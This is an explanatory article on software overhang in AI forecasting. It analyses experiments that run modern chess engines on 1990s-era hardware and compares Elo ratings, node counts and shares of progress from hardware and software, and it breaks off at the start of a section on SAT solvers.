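# Running modern algorithms on old hardware: what it shows about software overhang

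## What is software overhang, and how can old hardware reveal it?

Software overhang is the capability that existing hardware could deliver with better software. By later estimates, a desktop computer sold in the mid-1990s would play chess far better with a program from the late 2010s than it did with the programs of its day. It would need no new chip to do so, but in 1995 nobody knew how to write such a program.

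Software overhang matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence because, if it is large, a discovery in software could raise what AI can do, perhaps quickly, without anyone building more hardware. Nobody can directly measure the overhang in today's computers, since the better software does not exist yet. But for a machine from 1995, some thirty years of later software does exist, and a researcher can install it or estimate how it would run. The machine's latent capability is what it could do with the best software known later, beyond what it did at the time. This is only a lower bound on the overhang, because programmers in 2040 may get still more out of the same machine.

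Compute overhang is computing power that is available but not yet used to train or run AI, for example because a pause limited training while factories kept making chips. Developers can use it up by running existing programs on more chips, whereas using up a software overhang takes a better program but no extra chips. Authors have used the phrase "hardware overhang" for both because of how the phrase developed.

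### Where the idea came from

In their 2010 paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg start from an argument made by Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. It holds that cheap hardware will soon exceed the processing power of a human brain, and that the software for human-level AI will follow within about two decades once it does, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step, arguing that people can have fast computers without knowing how to program them for human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg ask what follows if the critics are right.

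Sandberg (2010) argued in *Why early singularities are softer* that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and later progress can go no faster than the growth of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough. When the program finally arrives, its owners can run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". As a hypothetical example, if hardware doubles every two years and the software comes twenty years late, the surplus is 2^10, enough to run about a thousand copies instead of one. He concluded that pessimists about software should expect a late and very sharp transition, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one.

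Before anyone writes the program in Sandberg's scenario, the existing chips could do much more with better software, which is software overhang. As soon as the program works, those same chips are spare capacity available to run it, which is compute overhang. Sandberg didn't need to separate the two because the first turns into the second overnight in his scenario. Later writers took up one idea or the other.

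Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, argued that if AI is limited by software, there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed by the time someone designs it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this situation a "computing overhang" and imagined digital minds copying themselves across the world's hardware until they outnumbered people. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry that dates mostly from October 2012 and cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, focuses on algorithms. It uses the term to mean that new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before, because earlier ones were suboptimal. Its examples are chess programs that search deeper on bigger machines and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which ran large numbers of operations in parallel. The entry's editors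 doubted that scaling up such methods was the best use of the hardware.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its widest audience, as part of an account of how fast a machine might go from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, presents his equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort people or machines apply) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. In the discussion under the guide, one participant found it odd that such cheap and useful hardware would still be unused when human-level AI arrived.

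The term "hardware overhang" has acquired several meanings. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, used it in *Hardware overhang* (2018) to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the pseudonymous author hippke, whose chess experiment began the line of work on old machines, defined it as sufficient compute with suboptimal algorithms, but was calling the same quantity "software overhang" by the end of the post. In the debate over pausing AI, "hardware overhang" now often means a backlog of chips that developers have not yet put to work, as it does in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

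*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post, reports that its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" means and got different answers. The most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim means nothing unless it specifies the methods. This objection is also relevant to software overhang. One reader replied that it still matters whether the field is one or a few easy insights away from needing much less compute. Both points seem right, and they are a good argument for studying old machines, where "better software" means particular programs that people have written and can run.

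### Counting computation and measuring strength

The usual unit of computation in AI is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A processor's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. A machine that performs a billion FLOP per second and spends three minutes on a chess move has used 180 billion FLOP on that move. Because the quantities get so large, people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^12 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^10. Traditional chess programs do little floating-point arithmetic, so their testers tend to measure computation in positions searched ("nodes") or millions of instructions per second instead.

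Running compute is what a finished program uses each time it plays, solves or answers. Development compute is what people used to make the program, including training, testing and failed experiments. According to hippke, creating a current neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. So when an old machine runs a modern program well, the experiment shows that the machine can handle the running compute. It doesn't show that anyone could have produced the program with the computers of the time, which is usually much more doubtful for a trained network.

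The compute-equivalent gain of better software is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for a given performance. A new program that plays as well as the old one on a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied this kind of gain by the growth in hardware to estimate "effective compute". Software that is 10 times more efficient, running on 100 times as much hardware, gives 1,000 times the effective compute. They described that estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper. The multiplication is straightforward only if the gain is the same on small and large machines, and the main difficulty in this subject is determining whether it is.

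Performance needs a scale as well, and chess has an unusually good one. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, designed his ratings so that the difference between two players predicts the score between them, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

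For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so P is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, and the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The current regulations of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023) use a table instead of the formula and give the same 0.76 for any difference between 198 and 206. An older edition of the FIDE handbook describes the formula as a close approximation to its tables. At 400 points, the formula gives 0.91 and the current table gives 0.92. Predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave them unchanged. This is why a rating that a program earned against other programs need not match the same figure earned against people.

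### Old and new programs on old and new machines

Comparing a 1997 program on a 1997 computer with a 2021 program on a 2021 computer shows the total progress over twenty-four years, but not how much came from programmers and how much from chip makers. Running each program on the other's computer as well makes it possible to separate the two. This four-way comparison covers the old program on old hardware, new on old, old on new, and new on new.

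Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, applied this design to SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. They credit the idea to Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about mixed-integer linear programming, in which a program optimizes quantities some of which must be whole numbers. In their version, a virtual Team SW runs new solvers on old hardware and competes against a virtual Team HW, which runs old solvers on new hardware. About two decades separate old from new. The contest tests whether someone at the start of that period would be better off with the future's software or its computers.

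The two unmixed results matter as much as the contest because, with all four results, one can measure how much new software adds on the old machine and how much it adds on the new one. If the two figures agree, software and hardware contribute independently, and a statement like "half the progress came from software" has a clear meaning. If new software adds more on the new machine, part of the progress requires both new software and new hardware and can't be credited to either alone. Fichte and colleagues warn that the two can never be completely separated, because programmers write for the features of new processors and hardware designers take account of what modern algorithms demand. They still thought that careful choices of machine and program would allow some conclusions, which seems fair as long as those conclusions are rough.

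### Christiano's two matches

In July 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up that overlap between software and hardware. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered between $1,000 and $10,000 to anyone who would run a convincing experiment on it. He wanted to know how easily research effort improves software, since future AI systems may supply a great deal of such effort, and chess had a long history with a consistent measure of performance. He divided progress in chess programs into three sources:

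- better software,
- bigger computers,
- software that is better adapted to the new, bigger computers.

The last of these, adaptation, is software improvement that helps only, or mainly, on larger machines. One person who replied to him gave the example of chess engines. Modern engines keep a very large table of positions in memory, while old engines had to work with far less memory. Finding a way to exploit a huge table is a real advance, but it has little value on a computer with no room for the table.

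Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the old hardware as it did in its day, and the experimenter reduces the new program's computation until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs at full strength on the new hardware, and the experimenter increases the old program's computation until it catches up. Purely for illustration, he supposed that the new program might need 1% of the old hardware's computation in the first match, and the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware's computation in the second.

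The match on old hardware measures improvement at the task the old program's developers were working on, because the new program gains little there from being adapted to big machines. The match on new hardware measures that improvement and the adaptation together. Christiano thought most published rates of software progress fall between the two, depending on the hardware the tester used. He also thought the old-hardware match understates what continued work could have achieved, because programmers stopped trying to get the best out of 1995 computers when people stopped buying them. Ideally, he would test an engine from a dedicated team still writing for tiny machines, but he would accept whichever modern engine does best on one.

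Other details of the proposal show how many ways this test can go wrong. He suggested comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship with a recent tournament-winning version of Stockfish, each on the hardware it had used in competition. The new program would have to stay within the old machine's memory as well as its speed. A third engine should check the results, in case one of the pair was especially good or bad against the other. The experimenter should also leave out, or at least measure separately, any knowledge that came from large computers later on: tables of solved endgames, books of opening moves, and rules that a program learned from huge numbers of games. A 1995 computer that looks up an answer in such a table benefits from computation that nobody could have run in 1995, so the test would count development compute as well as running compute. In the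 discussion, hippke answered that endgame tables and opening books usually have little influence. That may well be true for classical engines, but it doesn't address learned rules, which can make up most of a modern program.

In the same exchange, hippke endorsed a "4-case-test", with a 1997 and a 2021 engine each run on a 1997 and a 2021 PC. Christiano also asked for each engine's speed on each machine, and for two curves of playing strength against computation per engine, one with the old memory and one with the new. The curves are necessary because his matches are meant to find the point where two programs become equal, and four isolated ratings seldom include that point.

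### One pair of programs, two rates of progress

An invented example shows how much the results of the two matches can differ. The old program's rating is 1000 + 100 × log2(compute), and the new program's is 1200 + 150 × log2(compute), with compute in arbitrary units. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so each doubling of compute adds 100 points to the old program's rating and 150 to the new one's. (Real engines gain less from each doubling as they get stronger, but the example assumes constant gains to keep the arithmetic simple.) The old hardware supplies 16 units, which is four doublings from one unit, and the new hardware supplies 1,024, which is ten.

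On the old hardware, the old program reaches 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 points using 16 units of compute. The new program starts at 1,200 and gains 150 points per doubling, so it reaches 1,400 after one and a third doublings, or about 2.5 units. It therefore needs about 6 times less compute to match the old program. On the new hardware, the new program reaches 1,200 + 1,500 = 2,700. The old program gains 100 points per doubling, so it would need seventeen doublings to gain the 1,700 points required to match that score. That is 131,072 units, or 128 times the 1,024 units the new hardware supplies.

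The compute-equivalent gain between the same two programs is therefore either about 6 or exactly 128, even though neither measurement is wrong. If the programs are 25 years apart, a gain of 6 means that software efficiency doubled about every nine years, while a gain of 128 means it doubled about every three and a half. In Christiano's terms, the factor of 6 is improvement in the software itself, and the remaining factor of about 20 is adaptation.

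The four-way comparison gives the same picture in rating points.

| Invented ratings | Old hardware (16 units) | New hardware (1,024 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1400 | 2000 |
| New program | 1800 | 2700 |

Total progress is 1,300 points, from 1400 to 2700. New software adds 400 points on the old machine and 700 on the new one, so its share of the total is 31% or 54%, depending on which machine is used for the comparison. The extra 300 points appear only when the new software runs on the new hardware, because the two programs' slopes differ. If the new program also gained 100 points per doubling, it would be 200 points ahead on every machine, and the gain would be a factor of 4 in both matches. Because its slope is steeper, its lead shrinks on smaller machines, and below a sixteenth of a unit the old program is stronger.

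Running a modern program on an old computer measures its performance on that computer, and applying the result to larger machines or to problems other than chess requires further argument. One person who replied to Christiano objected that chess has a long, tidy record precisely because its progress was slow and steady, with many small tricks and no single breakthrough, whereas other problems have advanced in great leaps. Another pointed out that the strongest game-playing programs now depend on trained networks, which nobody could have trained on commodity processors twenty years earlier. Christiano answered that machine learning also looks like a slow accumulation of small tricks, and that someone who has learned the facts about several domains will usually predict a new one better than someone who has dismissed them all as unrepresentative. His answer is reasonable, but it supports studying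 other domains as well as chess.

Shulman and Sandberg's sharp transition requires both a large surplus and the missing software arriving nearly all at once. Old machines can provide evidence of a large surplus. But programmers took decades to write the software that reveals it, and installing the finished software on an old machine hides that delay. It is unclear whether latent capability in old machines is evidence about the speed of future progress. Concern about speed has since shifted to what happens when AI systems do the programming. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback loops could then overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress significantly. That argument depends partly on how much software can still improve on a given stock of chips and how hard those improvements are to make.

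## How strong is a modern chess engine on a 1990s computer?

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match in 1997 to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. In 2020 hippke estimated that a free program from 2016 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop PC from 1994. After more direct measurements in 2021, hippke revised the date to 1997. But the speeds and ratings published with those measurements imply a date of about 1993, or 1989 or earlier if the program is given as much time as Kasparov had.

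### How an engine turns speed into strength

A classical chess engine works through its legal moves from the current position, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. Each position it reaches is called a node. At the end of each line, it scores the position with a formula that counts the pieces and weighs features such as king safety. It then works backward, assuming each side chooses its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

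The number of lines grows very quickly with search depth. With 35 legal moves per position, looking two moves ahead for each side means 35^4 lines, or about 1.5 million. Engines skip most of them. For example, if one reply refutes a move, the engine doesn't need to examine the other replies. Newer programs are much better at choosing what to skip, so they search deeper while examining the same number of positions. They also score positions more accurately.

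The number of nodes an engine searches per move is its speed multiplied by its thinking time. A slow PC that searches 100,000 nodes and a fast PC that stops after 100,000 will choose nearly the same moves if both run the same program. A tester can therefore imitate a 1995 computer on a modern one by giving the engine less time per move. Hardware testers use the same relationship to measure processors. For example, SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* benchmark has them run Stockfish, the strongest free engine.

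Chess programs count and use nodes differently, so nodes are a poor unit for comparing them. Karaman (2019) measured about 3.5 million nodes per second for the engine Fritz 10 and 0.7 million for Hiarcs 10 on the same laptop (*Stockfish (20 kn/s) vs Fritz in Bahrain(3600 kn/s)*). Cutting a modern engine's thinking time to imitate old hardware also leaves it with more memory than an old machine would have had.

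### The 2020 estimate

For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it, and older engines that helped set the rating scale. hippke preferred Stockfish 8, which scores positions with a hand-written formula, because engines built on neural networks lost more strength on slow processors. hippke then used old benchmarks to convert node counts to millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS to calendar years.

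The engine was rated about 3400 on a modern PC and 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4, released in 1994, managed about 70 MIPS at 100 MHz. hippke estimated that the software overhang was slightly more than ten years at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. It was smaller on 386 machines, the generation before the 486, because a very slow computer can't do much with any program. hippke guessed that future engines would not increase the overhang beyond three orders of magnitude.

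According to the post, the engine's rating falls below 3000 points at "a few times 10^3" MIPS, described as two to three orders of magnitude below 10^5. The exponent in 10^3 is probably a mistake, since ratings that hippke later gave in reply to a reader imply a crossing near 190 MIPS, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude below 10^5.

### The 2021 measurements

After Christiano offered his prize, hippke repeated the experiment and published the commands and calibration. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021) starts from CCRL, a public rating list, which rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64 processor. Those games allowed 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds per move. Stockfish searched about 777,000 nodes per second on that processor, so the 3302 rating corresponds to about 17.5 million nodes per move.

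Stockfish then played itself with one side given half as much time, and hippke subtracted the measured rating loss from 3302. Repeating this twelve times gave the following ratings.

| Nodes per move | Rating | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,400 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,200 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,100 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,184,500 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,300 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,100 | 3097 | 108 |
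| 273,100 | 3030 | 67 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings of computing speed lowered Stockfish 8's rating by a total of 97 points, and the last four lowered it by 899. The engine can lose most of a modern computer's speed and still play almost as well, but on 1990s hardware every factor of two in speed makes a large difference to its strength.

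The ratings that hippke gave for the 2020 study cover the same steps as this table, and all are within 45 points of the table's ratings. The steps are labeled in MIPS, but the numbers are the same ones the table uses for thousands of nodes per move. So the 2020 study's 68 MIPS apparently meant about 68,000 nodes per move.

### Which PCs reach Kasparov's level?

hippke concluded from the new data that Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, while the best PC programs of the day got there only around 2006. To check the 1997 date, one needs to know how fast old machines run Stockfish, and a hobbyist had already measured that. In April 2017 hammerklavier, in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, reported getting Stockfish 6 to work on several PCs of the period, after more than two years of failed attempts. The 75 MHz Pentium searched 6,200 to 7,400 nodes per second, and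 a fast 133 MHz version of the 486 made by AMD searched 1,400 to 2,000. A 33 MHz 486 started at 500 and reached 1,000 after three minutes. A later summary in hammerklavier's thread gives about 2,000 for that chip and about 1,000 for a 33 MHz 386.

hippke used 6,200 for the Pentium 75, dated to 1995, and 1,000 for the 386, dated to 1989. Both match hammerklavier's results, so they were probably speeds for Stockfish 6, although hippke describes them as Stockfish 8 benchmarks. The list also has a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 at 127,000. Multiplying each speed by the thinking time gives nodes per move, and interpolating in the ladder gives a rating.

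| Machine | Nodes per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds per move | Rating at 3 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | about 2550 | about 3000 |
| AMD 486, 133 MHz | 1,400–2,000 | about 2685–2750 | about 3025–3055 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | about 2980 | about 3205 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | about 3250 | above 3302 |

On a Pentium 75 from 1995, the engine searches about 140,000 nodes in 22.5 seconds. That puts it roughly 130 points above Kasparov's rating of 2850, two years before the date in hippke's conclusion. The ladder reaches 2850 at about 83,000 nodes per move, or 3,700 per second. If speeds grew at a steady rate between the 386 of 1989 and the Pentium of 1995, PCs passed that speed in about 1993.

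The 1997 date can only be right if a good PC of that year was slower than the 1995 Pentium. Interpolating between the 1995 and 1999 machines gives about 28,000 nodes per second for 1997, nearly eight times what Stockfish 8 needs. hippke warns that for most years the match between speed and date could be off by "a factor of a few", which is not quite enough to explain the difference. The post doesn't show how speeds were converted to years in its chart, so it is unclear where the disagreement comes from.

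Thinking time matters even more. In their 1997 match, Kasparov and Deep Blue had two hours for 40 moves. That is three minutes per move, eight times as long as in hippke's calculation. With three minutes, Stockfish 8 needs only about 460 nodes per second to reach 83,000 nodes, and the 386 of 1989 is twice that fast. Kasparov's rating came from slow games, so three minutes is fairer for comparing engines with him. Old programs also play better with more time, so the longer limit doesn't necessarily widen the gap between old and new ones.

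Forum members had already argued over this in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (Blass, 2020). One tester guessed from fast games that Stockfish needs 80,000 to 150,000 nodes per second to play like a grandmaster. Blass answered with a match in which Stockfish averaged 187,000 nodes per move and beat Fruit 2.1, an older engine rated above 2800, by 70.5 to 29.5. At three minutes per move, a machine can search that many nodes at only about 1,000 per second. The score implies that Stockfish was about 150 points stronger, so its rating was at least 2950, and hippke's ladder gives 3000 at the same node count. The tester conceded that all of his own games had been much faster.

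The 2020 claim about the 486 also holds if the engine gets three minutes per move instead of 22.5 seconds. Searching 68,000 nodes in 22.5 seconds requires about 3,000 nodes per second, and even hammerklavier's 133 MHz chip was too slow for that. Searching them in three minutes requires about 380 nodes per second. In 2021, hippke said that measuring Stockfish's speed directly is probably better than estimating it from MIPS, and the 486 case supports this.

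The gap of "about ten years" is less certain than the machine ratings. hippke took the best PC programs from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. AI Impacts notes that the top program on that list passed the top human in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. But according to hippke, the Swedish testers were still using a 1200 MHz Athlon in 2005, a chip AMD had introduced around 2000. Some of the ten-year gap therefore reflects the age of the test machine. Scaling by clock speed gives Stockfish 8 at most about 390,000 nodes per second on that Athlon, roughly 100 times the 3,700 it needs. So the saving in compute at this level is about two orders of magnitude, the low end of hippke's range.

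The gap looks far larger with Deep Blue. Rubery (2024), in *Mark Rubery Chess*, writes that it searched 200 million positions per second and that current engines on a smartphone would beat it easily. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, more than 400,000 times the 83,000 that Stockfish 8 seems to need. That ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain, because Deep Blue's 480 special-purpose chips needed much less computation per position than a general processor does. No one knows Deep Blue's rating precisely, either. It won its match 3½ to 2½, a margin worth about 60 points but based on just six games, and hippke admits that placing it at 2900 was somewhat arbitrary.

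Nobody appears to have played a long series of rated games on a real 486 or Pentium with a modern engine. The closest test is a 14-game match that a forum member described in reply to Lejeune, in *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz*. Stockfish 6 ran on a 150 MHz device at 5,000 nodes per second. It played MChess, a leading program of the early 1990s, which ran at 300,000 nodes per second, about 150 times as fast as it would have on a 486 of its day. Stockfish scored 12.5 of the 14 points. The device's owner thought it was close to a 50 MHz 486, but hammerklavier's measurements put it nearer the Pentium 75. Fourteen games are too few for a precise rating, but it is hard to explain such a lopsided score against a much faster opponent by luck.

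### Old engines on new hardware

hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also tried Christiano's second match, which instead gives the old program extra computation until it catches up with the new one. Christiano and hippke both wanted to use Fritz, but versions before the 2001 release don't support the interface that modern testing tools use. hippke chose Rebel 6.0 instead, an engine of similar standing whose author had converted it to that interface.

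Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish in an overnight run. Without any draws or wins, hippke couldn't measure the difference in strength or how much extra computation would close it. Rebel 6.0 is rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 13 is rated 3544. hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games from that gap of 1,129 points. Under the Elo formula, however, Rebel's expected score is 0.0015 per game, or about one draw every 333 games. The chance of no draws in 1,000 games would then be about 5%, and lower if Rebel played better on the faster computer. The formula may be inaccurate for gaps this large, or the adaptor Rebel needed may have weakened its play. hippke estimated that collecting ten draws would take about a day on a 16-core machine, but didn't have one available while on vacation and invited others to try.

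A smaller comparison, between Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021), did produce a ratio. In games of 30 seconds or less, the old version needed about 32 times more computation to match the new one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same period, good processors that cost under $1,000 became about 8 times faster, going from 10 million to 78 million nodes per second. New hardware alone would therefore not have let Stockfish 3 catch up, since software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

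hippke also expressed this as shares of the rating gain. Eight times the compute was worth 189 points to Stockfish 3. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on CCRL's list or 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of progress. This division seems to use the wrong total. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they contain only the contribution of software. Total progress is 189 + 379 = 568 points, or 189 + 631 = 820, and the share of hardware is then 33% or 23%.

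An earlier test found the opposite. Bob Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, compared its 1995 and 2010 versions on the same computer. In *Final results*, posted under the name bob, he reported that the new version was 360 points stronger, based on runs of 30,000 games each. To estimate the value of hardware, he halved the old version's thinking time twice, which lowered its rating by 76 and then 88 points. He estimated that hardware had improved by a factor of about 1,000, or ten doublings, which at roughly 80 points per doubling gave 800 points. By this estimate, about one third of the total gain came from software and two thirds from hardware. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, had expected software to matter more but changed his mind after reading Hyatt's post.

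Asked on a forum how close Crafty had been to the best programs, Hyatt answered that it was competitive with anything in the mid-1990s but probably 200 to 300 points behind the leader, Rybka, by 2010. He said that hardware would still have an edge if he added those points to the software side. But software could then reach 660 points, more than the 600 that hardware would have if a doubling were worth 60 points instead of 80. Estimates elsewhere also range widely. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of improvement in several fields, including chess and Go, to computing power.

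Hyatt's and hippke's results conflict less than the difference in their percentages suggests, because they cover different periods. Hyatt's hardware doubled in speed about every year and a half, and hippke's about every 2.7 years. Even with Hyatt's adjustment, software gained at most 44 points a year in his period, compared with 47 in hippke's, based on CCRL figures. Most of the shift toward software therefore comes from slower hardware growth.

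Christiano answered his own question using graphs from hippke that compared the championship version of Fritz with Stockfish 8, which has no trained network. He concluded that with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. Modern hardware would have reduced the spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. By that measure, software mattered several times less than hardware. He added that software mattered more if the target is the playing strength of 2015, which the old programs basically can't reach on any amount of hardware.

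hippke's ladder gives a rough check on the factor of 50. Stockfish 8 needs about 16,000 nodes per move to equal Rebel's 2415. A 90 MHz Pentium should search about 7,400 nodes per second, judging by the 75 MHz model, which is 167,000 nodes in 22.5 seconds or 1.3 million in three minutes. The saving is therefore about 11-fold at the short time and 86-fold at the long one, on either side of Christiano's figure. A factor of 50 over twenty years means that software efficiency doubled about every three and a half years.

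Matches at a higher level of play show faster gains, as one would expect if part of the progress is adaptation to bigger machines. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, who credited ten years of progress to hardware alone. He ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program, on a desktop about 50 times faster. Komodo won 5–1, so in this match eight years of software progress more than made up for the slower hardware. However, Silver played only six games, entering the moves by hand, and one reader doubted that a 2006 program could make full use of a 2014 processor.

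Few people have followed up on these tests since 2021. In November 2025 a TalkChess member played the 2011 version of Stockfish, with two hours for the game, against the 2025 version, with one minute. The new version won with milliseconds left on its clock. When he later had the old version analyse the position where it had gone wrong, it found the better move in less time than it had used during the game, so he attributed the error to bad luck. One game is weak evidence about the ratio, and nobody seems to have repeated hippke's full ladder.

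### How far can one trust the ratings?

hippke's ladder starts from a rating that Stockfish earned against other engines, while Kasparov earned his against people. A reader asked whether a rating of 2800 meant the same in the 1990s as it does today, and hippke replied that the number should be fair in both eras. That deals with inflation over time, but the two scales could still differ by a constant amount.

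Karaman estimated Stockfish's rating on the human scale by slowing down recent versions and playing them against older programs that had competed against humans in tournaments. He got about 2612 at 1,000 nodes per second, 2950 at 10,000 and 3035 at 20,000. One critic noted that the estimate for 10,000 depended on a program with only nine games against people, so it could be off by 150 points or more. Karaman's test at 10,000 nodes per second allowed about 150,000 nodes per move in a 40-move game. His 2950 is close to the 2985 that hippke's ladder gives for that many nodes. Around 60,000 nodes per move, Karaman's figure is about 175 points below the ladder, although he was using a newer Stockfish. Even on Karaman's figures, the Pentium 75 reaches Kasparov's level at either thinking time, and the 386 and the AMD 486 reach it at three minutes per move, when both search more than 150,000 nodes.

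Some direct evidence comes from games against people. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) describes a program on a handheld computer that scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament, a performance rating of 2938. Karaman says the device ran at 528 MHz and searched about 20,000 nodes per second, or perhaps 100,000 by Fritz's counting method. That makes it similar to a 1999 desktop PC. For slower computers, the claim of world-champion strength depends on ratings carried over from games between programs.

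Self-play is another possible source of error. The difference between 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests and 379 on the CCRL list suggests that an engine's lead looks too large when its opponent is an older copy of itself. The direct match supports the lower figure, since the five doublings that Stockfish 3 needed come to 315 points at 63 points per doubling. Every step in hippke's ladder is a self-play match. If those steps are inflated by the same proportion, the 325-point fall from 3302 to the Pentium 75's level would shrink to about 195, and slow Stockfish would be rated near 3107. Hippke's estimate of the overhang would then be too low. The bias may not be large, since the 2020 study also used other engines and produced nearly the same ladder.

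Memory has the opposite effect. hippke left it at modern levels in all the tests, while Zenmastur (2020), in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, and others disagreed about how much a 486 owner might have had. Lejeune put the typical amount at 4 to 8 MB, and Zenmastur thought an unusual home system could have had 64 MB. According to sources hippke found, the size of the position table changes Stockfish's strength by only a few points. This is plausible at low node counts, because even at 16 bytes per position, 140,000 positions fill just over 2 MB. A three-minute search on the Pentium would fill about 18 MB, slightly more than the 16 MB table that hammerklavier used on the real machine. Memory is a much bigger obstacle for engines with neural networks.

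Opening books and endgame tables matter little here, since hippke's published commands load neither. hippke guessed that the largest endgame tables, which take up 140 terabytes, are worth about 50 points. *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish developers' notes, gives 10.6 points, plus or minus 2.3, for the smaller six-piece set. The compute used to develop the engine is harder to exclude. As hippke explained to Christiano, engine developers play thousands of quick games to test each change, which programmers in 1994 could not have done on their own computers. Some of Stockfish 8's strength therefore comes from modern hardware, even though it contains no trained network.

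The ladder is also noisy. Halving the time from 546,100 nodes lowers the rating by 67 points, the next halving by 53, and the one after that by 175. The true curve can't have that shape. hippke played 100 games at the first step and raised the number to 1,000 in the second half. With 100 games and many draws, the standard error is about 20 points per step, so the first few rating drops are hardly distinguishable from zero. By the Pentium 75's level, the errors could add up to about 50 points, but near Kasparov's rating that corresponds to a factor of only about 1.2 in speed, or less than a year of hardware progress.

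Finally, nobody has written a modern engine for these computers. hippke thought that running Stockfish 8 unchanged might waste "a factor of a few" in speed. The forum's measurements support this. Karaman cited a benchmark of 5,626 nodes per second for a 150 MHz Pentium, lower than hammerklavier's result on a chip with half the clock speed. hammerklavier had compiled a version specifically for the Pentium and found it much faster than the one for the 386. When Christiano asked whether Stockfish's developers aim for such low node counts, hippke replied that their test games run at a few million nodes per move and that probably nobody optimizes for anything lower. An engine written today for the Pentium 75 would almost certainly beat the ratings in the table.

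## What happens when new SAT solvers run on a 1999 computer?

SAT solvers have been tested on old hardware more directly than chess programs, for which most of the evidence comes from modern machines slowed down to imitate old ones. Fichte and colleagues ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a working PC from 1999, and compared them with solvers from 2003 on a server bought in 2019. Each side ran three solvers on 200 problems, so the maximum score was 600. The new solvers on the old machine scored 277, and the old solvers on the new machine scored 272. New solvers on the new machine scored 559, far more than the two separate gains added together would give.

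### From backtracking to clause learning

The formula in a SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause offers alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with three clauses:

- A or B
- not A or C
- not B or not C

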